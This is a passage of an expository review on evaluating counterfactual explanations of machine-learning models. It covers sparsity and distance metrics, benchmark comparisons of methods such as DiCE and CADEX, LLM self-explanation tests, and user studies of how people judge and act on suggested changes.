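| Any change | Exactly the nearest | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest change | Valid | about 40% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Smallest change | Excess distance | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Smallest change | Exactly the nearest | 26% | 24% | 18% |

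With the first prompt, o3 often made changes so large that they were bound to work. When it had to make a house expensive enough, it returned the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. With the second prompt, o3 usually changed too little. Across all seven models, average validity on the income data fell from 97% with the first prompt to 36% with the second.

The conflict appeared with an L1 distance weighted by the inverse of the MAD as well as with the Gower distance. Under the first prompt, Llama 3.3 70B produced valid counterfactuals for every house, with an excess of 0.14 of the largest distance in the data. Under the second prompt, the excess was 0.02, but 87% of the counterfactuals were invalid.

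Excess distances are low under the second prompt partly because the average leaves out failures. Mayne and colleagues note that a small change tends to work only when the original input was already near the boundary, and those cases remain in the average. The share of exact matches doesn't have this bias because it includes every case. Averaged over all models and datasets, it rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, so asking for the smallest change did help, but much less than the excess distances suggest.

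The researchers also looked for the cause of the failures. Unstable predictions can't explain most of them, because when the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama, 91% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid every time. Poor arithmetic can't explain the strongest models' failures either, since the three reasoning models picked the nearest of four candidates at least 98% of the time. But in 30 reasoning traces from one of these models, the researchers found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

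Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran a similar test on text, using film reviews and pairs of sentences. Among ten models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, the share of valid counterfactuals rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between validity and general ability, perhaps because their smallest model already had 27 billion parameters. In the study by Kalyvas and colleagues, a prompt telling the models to identify the key evidence before editing it made the edits smaller but less likely to change the prediction, so a comparison by closeness alone would have favoured that prompt.

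### One explanation, many numbers

Kalyvas and colleagues define closeness as 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text, so a high number is good, unlike with L1. To see how far such conventions can differ, take applicant R, who gets the loan by raising income alone by 1.25, and suppose that each of the bank's four features ranges from −3 to 3:

| Form of the score | Value | Better if |
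|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | 1 | low |
| Share of features changed | 0.25 | low |
| Share of features unchanged | 0.75 | high |
| Number changed, with a minus sign | −1 | high |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.25 | low |
| Average absolute change per feature | 0.31 | low |
| The same average, with a minus sign | −0.31 | high |
| 1 minus the Gower distance | 0.95 | high |

Papers use the name "sparsity" for the measures in all of the first four rows. Ahmed and colleagues report the number of changes, *FlowCF* and *CEL* report the share of features changed, and Mazzine and Martens report the share unchanged. In *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021) negate the number of changes because their software searches for the highest score.

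Applicant A's pertinent positive keeps only income, so it scores 3 out of 4 on Artelt and Hammer's count of switched-off features, the best possible score for a non-empty explanation. For a counterfactual, where the score counts changes, 3 out of 4 would be poor.

Converting between the first four rows requires only the number of features, provided that the paper states whether it counts one-hot columns separately. It is harder to tell whether a higher score means more or fewer changed features if the paper uses the term inconsistently. *CEL* defines sparsity as the share of features changed and praises DiCE for the "lowest sparsity", but it also credits GLANCE with "higher sparsity" than a method that changes more features.

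The same name can refer to different quantities. In *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues define sparsity as the number of changed categorical features plus the total size of the changes to numerical ones. They use "data manifold closeness" for nearness to the training data. If the most similar applicant in that data is 0.2 away from R's counterfactual, the distance is 0.2 whether R's income had to rise by 1.25 or by 12. Mazzine and Martens expand "MAD" as "median absolute deviation" in their text but "mean absolute deviation" in their table of measures.

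### The number of features

The share of features changed and the average change per feature both improve when the data contains more features that don't need to change. Suppose the bank adds 36 fields that have no influence on its decision. R's counterfactual is still a raise of 1.25, but the share of features changed falls from 0.25 to 0.025, and the average change per feature falls from 0.31 to 0.03.

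The datasets that Mazzine and Martens used have between 4 and 617 features. The iris data has four, so changing a single feature leaves 75% unchanged, and no valid counterfactual can score higher. With 617 features, a counterfactual can change 43 of them and still score 93%.

Plain counts and sums have the reverse problem. They tend to be higher for datasets with more features, so those datasets have the most influence on an average, as do any with unusually large distances. Publishing the results for each dataset separately avoids both problems.

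### Reporting by number of changes and against real pairs

An average score can also differ from the score of every explanation it summarises. Suppose method C always changes three features, while method D changes one feature in half the cases and five in the other half. Both have an average L0 score of 3, although D never changes three features.

In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) reviewed 100 methods and proposed that researchers all report how many counterfactuals change one, two, three, four and five features, because distance averages "can hide a lot". These counts would distinguish C from D.

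They also propose reporting coverage, the share of test cases that receive a good counterfactual. Only 22 of the 100 methods came with any such figure. Failures lower a method's coverage because the denominator includes every test case, but the result depends on how "good" is defined. Keane and colleagues suggest a rough limit of three changes, while an earlier paper by Keane and Smyth used two. D covers half the cases under either limit, while C covers all of them with a limit of three and none with a limit of two. Publishing the full breakdown lets readers apply their own limit.

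For closeness, they recommend a ratio:

relative distance = average distance to the generated counterfactuals / average distance to the nearest real cases of the other class

If a method's counterfactuals are 1.25 away on average and the nearest real cases are 2.5 away, the relative distance is 0.5. This ratio is easier to compare across datasets than a plain L1 score, because adding features or spreading out the data usually increases both distances. It still depends on how the features are scaled relative to one another.

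A low ratio doesn't mean that the counterfactual is better, as an example from Keane and colleagues shows. For a recording of brain activity, the nearest real case of the other class had an L1 distance of 38.29, while the 2017 method generated a counterfactual at a distance of 3.88. The ratio is 0.10, but the generated recording contains a spike unlike anything in the data. Keane and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of being closer than real cases is an assumption that still needs testing, and recommend also reporting the share of unrealistic counterfactuals.

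### Sets of counterfactuals

Some methods return several counterfactuals so that people can choose between them. Suppose a method offers R three options: raising income by 1.25, savings by 2.5, or years in the job by 2.5. Their average L1 score is 2.08. A method that returns only the raise in income scores 1.25 and looks better, although the first method offers the same option and two others. Scoring only the closest option would correct this, but it would also reward methods for returning many candidates.

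Variety makes some distance unavoidable. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two counterfactuals is never more than the sum of their distances from the original input. Averaging over all pairs in a set gives

average distance from the original ≥ ½ × average distance between members

Under L0, L1 or the Euclidean distance, the members of a set must be at least half as far from the original, on average, as they are from each other. On German Credit with a neural network, Ahmed and colleagues measured an average Euclidean distance of 1.07 between the members of DiCE's sets, so the members had to be at least 0.54 from the original on average, and they were 1.10 away. Another method, Diverse Dist., produced members much closer to the original, at 0.23, but they were also only 0.26 apart.

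Validity can be measured in two ways when a method produces a set of counterfactuals for each case. Yuan and colleagues count a case as solved if at least one of its five counterfactuals is valid, while Ahmed and colleagues also report the share of all counterfactuals that are valid. If each of the five independently had a 50% chance of being valid, the first measure would be about 97% and the second about 50%.

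How researchers select counterfactuals from a larger set also affects the scores. Furman and colleagues generated up to 100 counterfactuals per case with each method that can produce several, then picked ten valid ones at random. This gives every such method a set of the same size, but the scores don't describe the best options it found. Furman and colleagues expect methods that return a single counterfactual to score better because they don't have to provide variety.

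### What the benchmarks found

Mazzine and Martens ran ten algorithms with default settings on neural networks trained on 22 datasets, with 3,925 cases in total. The best algorithm on success rate, CADEX, solved 90% of them. These algorithms had the best average ranks on the two scores, including statistical ties:

| Data | Sparsity | L1 divided by the MAD |
|---|---|---|
| All | SEDC, SynAS | Growing Spheres |
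| Numerical | SEDC | both versions of ALIBIC |
| Mixed | SEDC, SynAS | SEDC |

The paper is inconsistent about which method, SEDC or SynAS, left 93% of the features unchanged on average and which left 87%. The 93% must be for SynAS, because its averages for categorical, numerical and mixed data were 92%, 88% and 98%, all above 87%. SEDC therefore changed more features, but it ranked slightly higher because it failed less often.

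On numerical data, the best average for the MAD-weighted score was about 570,000, which would mean that the average feature moved by more than half a million MADs. The average is probably this high because one or more features have a MAD close to zero. Ranks are much more informative than averages here, and comparing two methods case by case is clearer still. On mixed data, SEDC's explanations were closer than those of Growing Spheres in 44.5% of cases, further away in 26.8% and equally close in the rest.

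The rankings changed when Mazzine and Martens also required the counterfactuals to be realistic, for example by keeping exactly one category active in each group of one-hot columns. Growing Spheres solved 77% fewer cases. CADEX still solved 65% of all cases and ranked first on both scores because the other algorithms failed so often. It left only 44% of the features unchanged, compared with 65% for the algorithm ranked second on sparsity.

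*CEL* compares 14 methods on 18 datasets and also finds no overall winner. DiCE and the prototype method gave the sparsest explanations. CADEX and the 2017 method gave the closest, where distance combines Euclidean distance with a count of changed categories. The prototype method changed most of the features in Moreira and colleagues' diabetes results, but those results were for a decision tree, whereas *CEL* used logistic regression and neural networks.

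In some of the comparisons reported by Ahmed and colleagues, failures do not affect the averages. On credit data with a linear model, CoGS and the 2017 method were both valid in every case. CoGS changed fewer columns on average (1 versus 7.72), but its average distance was larger (0.331 versus 0.128). Four other methods changed all 20 columns, even though the benchmark requires sex and age group to stay fixed. Some of these changes may be tiny, because the formula for the count includes no tolerance.

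On the same credit data, the 2017 method's counterfactuals were also much closer than DiCE's, with an average distance of 0.128 compared with 0.712. Furman and colleagues found the opposite on both of their credit-default datasets, with distances of 4.49 and 8.59 for the 2017 method and 1.04 and 3.48 for DiCE. The two studies differ in their models, data preparation and software, and Furman and colleagues averaged over several counterfactuals per case for DiCE. The published averages don't show which of these differences reversed the order.

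## Whether people prefer sparse and close explanations

Benchmarks rank methods by L0 and L1 on the assumption that fewer and smaller changes serve people better. Researchers usually argue that an explanation with few changes should be easier to understand, and that a small change should take less effort to carry out. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, trace the first claim to psychological research on people's preference for explanations with fewer causes. They found little evidence that people accept or act on counterfactuals with low scores.

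Keane and colleagues found user studies in only 36 of the 117 papers they surveyed. They knew of no study that had checked which distance measure best matches how similar two cases seem to people. An explanation can be very close to the original case and still make no sense, such as a house with 2.312 rooms when the original has two.

Some existing studies ask people whether they like an explanation, some ask whether they would act on it, and others test whether it helps them understand the model. A result for one of these measures may not hold for the others.

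### Liking an explanation

Keane and colleagues describe experiments at the University of Ulm that varied the number of changed features. People rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, describe what appears to be the same work but give the preferred number as three or four. Förster, Klier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence*, asked 164 people to evaluate explanations and found that concreteness, coherence and relevance mattered most.

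Liedeker and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings. They selected 85 of the counterfactuals they had generated for mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and 167 people rated 12 each. The participants saw the original input and the counterfactual side by side, with the changes highlighted. They answered five questions, including whether the explanation was plausible and whether it was satisfying, and the researchers averaged the answers to get a combined rating.

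Across all 85 counterfactuals, the correlations of L0 and L1 with the combined rating were both between −0.1 and 0.1. Only one of the seven measures tested had a significant correlation with the rating, at 0.31. That measure compares the counterfactual's distance from training cases of its new class with its distance from cases of other classes.

The results differed between datasets. For mushrooms, both scores had moderate to strong negative correlations with several ratings, and Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, the correlations were mostly positive, which they interpret as a preference for more comprehensive explanations. In the heart data, the scores had no consistent relation to the ratings.

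The direction of the mushroom result is uncertain. Answers ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a lower number is a better rating, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. Without a reversal, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred more changes. The average ratings seem to use the original scale, because understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, and on a reversed scale that would mean people found the explanations less understandable than satisfying. The researchers may still have reversed the scale for the correlations, but the overall result is close to zero either way.

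The scores may still matter even if the correlation is close to zero. All the counterfactuals came from one method, which probably narrowed the range of scores. If nearly every explanation changes three or four features, the ratings can't show how much people would dislike ten changes. Opposite preferences in different datasets could also cancel out when the datasets are combined.

The study was also small for this purpose. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. With all 85 counterfactuals pooled, it had the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.3. On the other hand, there were 126 correlations (seven measures, six ratings and three datasets), so about six would be significant by chance even if none of the measures were related to the ratings.

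Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from every combination of the seven measures. Every type of model they report results for did worse, on average, than predicting the mean rating. This may be partly because they had so few counterfactuals for training.

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used people's ratings of complexity instead of counting features. Their data contains ratings of 30 explanations by 206 people, ten of whom they excluded. Participants rated overall satisfaction and six other qualities from 1 to 6, and complexity from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal.

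With the other ratings held constant, a one-point higher rating for feasibility or for trust (the belief that the suggested change would bring about the desired result) was associated with a satisfaction rating about 0.36 points higher. For complexity, the difference was only 0.08 points. Domnich and colleagues conclude that complexity is partly independent of satisfaction, and that more detail does not necessarily make people less satisfied.

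But this analysis fits a straight line, which is a poor test when the ideal is in the middle of the scale. Suppose satisfaction averages 2 for explanations that are too simple, 5 for those that are just right and 2 for those that are too complex. The best straight line is then flat, even though satisfaction depends strongly on complexity. The ratings show some of this pattern, since high satisfaction was most common near 0 and low satisfaction was more common at the extremes.

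L0 also differs from perceived complexity and feasibility. In one of the 30 explanations, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. The L0 score is 1, but getting the degree would take years.

### Accepting a suggestion and acting on it

Tominaga and colleagues asked separately whether people accepted an explanation and whether they would act on it. They recruited 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and asked them to imagine applying for one. Participants submitted their real details on 16 features, including education, job position and working hours. All later received a rejection and five alternative profiles that would supposedly have got the loan.

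The researchers took these profiles from a pool of 4,057 real people. For each participant, they chose one of the profiles with the lowest L0 score, one of those with the lowest L1 score, and three at random. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each profile was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and whether they would make the changes it involved. The researchers excluded from the analysis any profiles involving changes that participants considered impossible.

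Neither score was related to whether people accepted the explanation. Some participants doubted that a small change could have changed the outcome. One asked "That's it?" about a suggestion that changed only their education, from junior college to university. Another fully accepted a suggestion with ten changes, including a promotion from employee to president, saying "The career is too different".

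Willingness to act depended on both scores. It was highest at the smallest distances, fell as the distance grew, and then levelled off. One participant wrote, "If it was just working hours, I'd do it in a heartbeat". Reducing the distance may therefore do little to motivate people unless the suggestion becomes very close. The researchers analysed L0 and L1 separately, so the results don't show which mattered more.

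The participants who doubted the small changes had good reason to. The imaginary lender rejected anyone who wanted to borrow more than a quarter of their annual income, and every participant had asked for a third. Income was not among the 16 features. The suggested profiles came from people who earned enough to pass this hidden rule, whatever their other features were. One suggestion was to work from home for two more hours a day, which would not have got anyone the loan. People might be more willing to accept a small change that affects the decision.

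The study also measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

### Personal weights and limits

A change that is easy for one person can be hard for another. Suppose applicant R finds it four times as hard to raise income as to raise savings by the same number of standard deviations. We can represent this with a weight of 0.8 for income and 0.2 for savings:

| Option for R | L1 | L1 with R's weights |
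|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Raise savings by 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Raising income has the lower plain L1 score, but R would prefer to raise savings. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested how often people's preferences match such scores. In a pilot study, 20 people compared 20 pairs of suggestions for rejected loan applicants. They chose the option with the lower plain L1 score in 63.8% of cases and the sparser option in about 69%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

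These figures depend on how the researchers selected the pairs. They guessed how hard each feature is to change, weighted L1 by those guesses, and used only pairs in which plain L1 and weighted L1 favoured different options. The 63.8% is therefore how often people preferred the option plain L1 favoured in these pairs, not how often they prefer the closer of two ordinary options.

Leaving out the pairs where both scores agreed could have biased the figure in either direction. It made plain L1 look worse than it is if the guessed weights roughly matched people's views, and better if the weights went against them. The participants' comments suggest that the weights went against their views at least sometimes. One person, for example, would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrowed less, which did not fit the researchers' weights.

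The 69% for sparsity comes from the same pairs. With only five features, the two options must sometimes have changed the same number of features, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers counted these ties.

For their main study, Choudhury and colleagues estimated separate weights for each of 41 people. They used a method that Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, had proposed. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each feature i a strength βᵢ that is higher if the person finds the feature easier to change:

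probability of preferring to change i over j = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

If savings has a strength of 1 and income has a strength of 0, the person would prefer changing savings to changing income 73% of the time. The cost of changing a feature is −βᵢ, and the L1 score uses these costs as weights.

This last step is tricky because adding the same number to every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the ratios between the costs, which can affect which option has the lowest weighted score. Choudhury and colleagues scale the costs to add up to 1, but don't explain how they choose the starting point or deal with negative costs.

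Each participant first chose one suggestion from each of 25 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to estimate that person's weights. In a second interview, the participants saw 15 new pairs in which one option scored better on plain L1 and the other scored better on L1 with their own weights. They chose the option that fitted their own weights 80.2% of the time, and only two people chose the other option in most cases.

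Plain L1 therefore won about 20% of these comparisons, versus 63.8% in the pilot. Its success rate depends heavily on what it is compared with, so neither figure is a general measure of how well it predicts people's choices.

The interviewers also looked for limits by increasing a preferred change until the participant rejected it or switched to the other option. One participant would not accept any suggestion that required a credit score above 780, because reaching that score would take years of on-time payments. Another thought that raising their income by more than 20% was unrealistic without changing jobs. A weighted sum can't represent such limits, because smaller changes in other features can offset a large change in one.

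Choudhury and colleagues combined the weights and limits in a model of how people choose. It discards every option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the remaining option with the lowest weighted L1 score. They report that it predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy.

This figure comes from 27 correct predictions out of 32, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 93% even if we treat the cases as independent. The interviews about limits covered 369 scenarios, but the researchers kept only those in which the participant had found both options acceptable, so the figure tests only the weights. The researchers built the model from the same interviews and acknowledge that it may fit them better than it would fit new data.

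There had been little earlier evidence from real users. The evaluation in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) relied on three research assistants, who imagined they were users with preferences the researchers had assigned.

Personal weights also require many answers from each person. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) found that Bradley-Terry methods worked best, but only when language models supplied additional comparisons in place of people. Such comparisons could help estimate which changes are hard for most people, but they are less likely to capture what a particular applicant finds hard.

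### Understanding the model

Warren and colleagues tested understanding with a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses five features: weight, gender, units of alcohol, duration of drinking, and whether the person's stomach is full or empty. In 40 training cases, 127 participants guessed the app's prediction and then saw the correct answer. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit after 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. A second group saw a cause ("because he drank 4 units"), and a third saw only a statement of the result. All participants then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

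| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Statement only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals improved people's predictions slightly compared with the plain statement. People were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, but counterfactuals did not help them predict significantly better than causal explanations did, so satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for a test of understanding.

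Every counterfactual in this study changed only one feature, so the study couldn't test whether fewer changes are easier to understand. It did find that people predicted more accurately when they had to consider gender or stomach fullness, which each had two possible values, than one of the three numerical features. Their accuracy improved from the training cases to the new cases only for those two features.

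This pattern did not depend on the type of explanation, so it may reflect how easily people learn about such features in general. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of different values could be the cause, since the cases contained 60 different durations and 36 different weights.

*Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2024) is a later, extended version of a follow-up study. Choudhury and colleagues describe the original version as two experiments with over 330 people, who found counterfactuals with categorical changes easier to interpret than those that mixed categorical and continuous changes.

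L0 ignores this difference, and L1 can favor changes to numerical features, which people found harder. When each change of category carries a flat penalty, as in the Gower distance, a search tends to change the numerical features instead.

The best evidence in favour of closeness comes from a game in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022). Players fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank depending on the combination. After every two rounds, the players saw combinations that would have worked better. One group saw the closest such combinations, and the other saw only combinations from the training data, which the researchers considered more plausible.

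The group given the closest combinations had larger packs by the end, although the researchers had expected the plausible ones to be more helpful. The difference was significant in the last two of the 12 rounds. But both groups found the feedback about equally helpful and usable.

The more successful group was also no better at explaining the rules. When asked which plants mattered, its members classified an average of 2.85 of the five correctly, compared with 3.21 in the other group, a difference that was not significant. Random guessing would give 2.5. Players could improve their results by copying the suggested combinations, so a larger pack doesn't necessarily mean they understood the model. The size of the pack also carried over from one round to the next, which would magnify a small early advantage.

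Another reason for caution is that Kuhl and colleagues excluded 26 of the 100 participants for careless or suspicious answers, 10 from the group with the closest combinations and 16 from the other.

The game also removed some of the main difficulties of real decisions. The players didn't know what aliens eat, so they couldn't recognise an unrealistic suggestion or benefit from a realistic one. Adding a leaf took no effort, whereas a loan applicant may need years to raise their income. The players also had 12 attempts, which a rejected applicant rarely gets. The experiment shows that small corrections can help beginners improve at an unfamiliar task when they can try again immediately.
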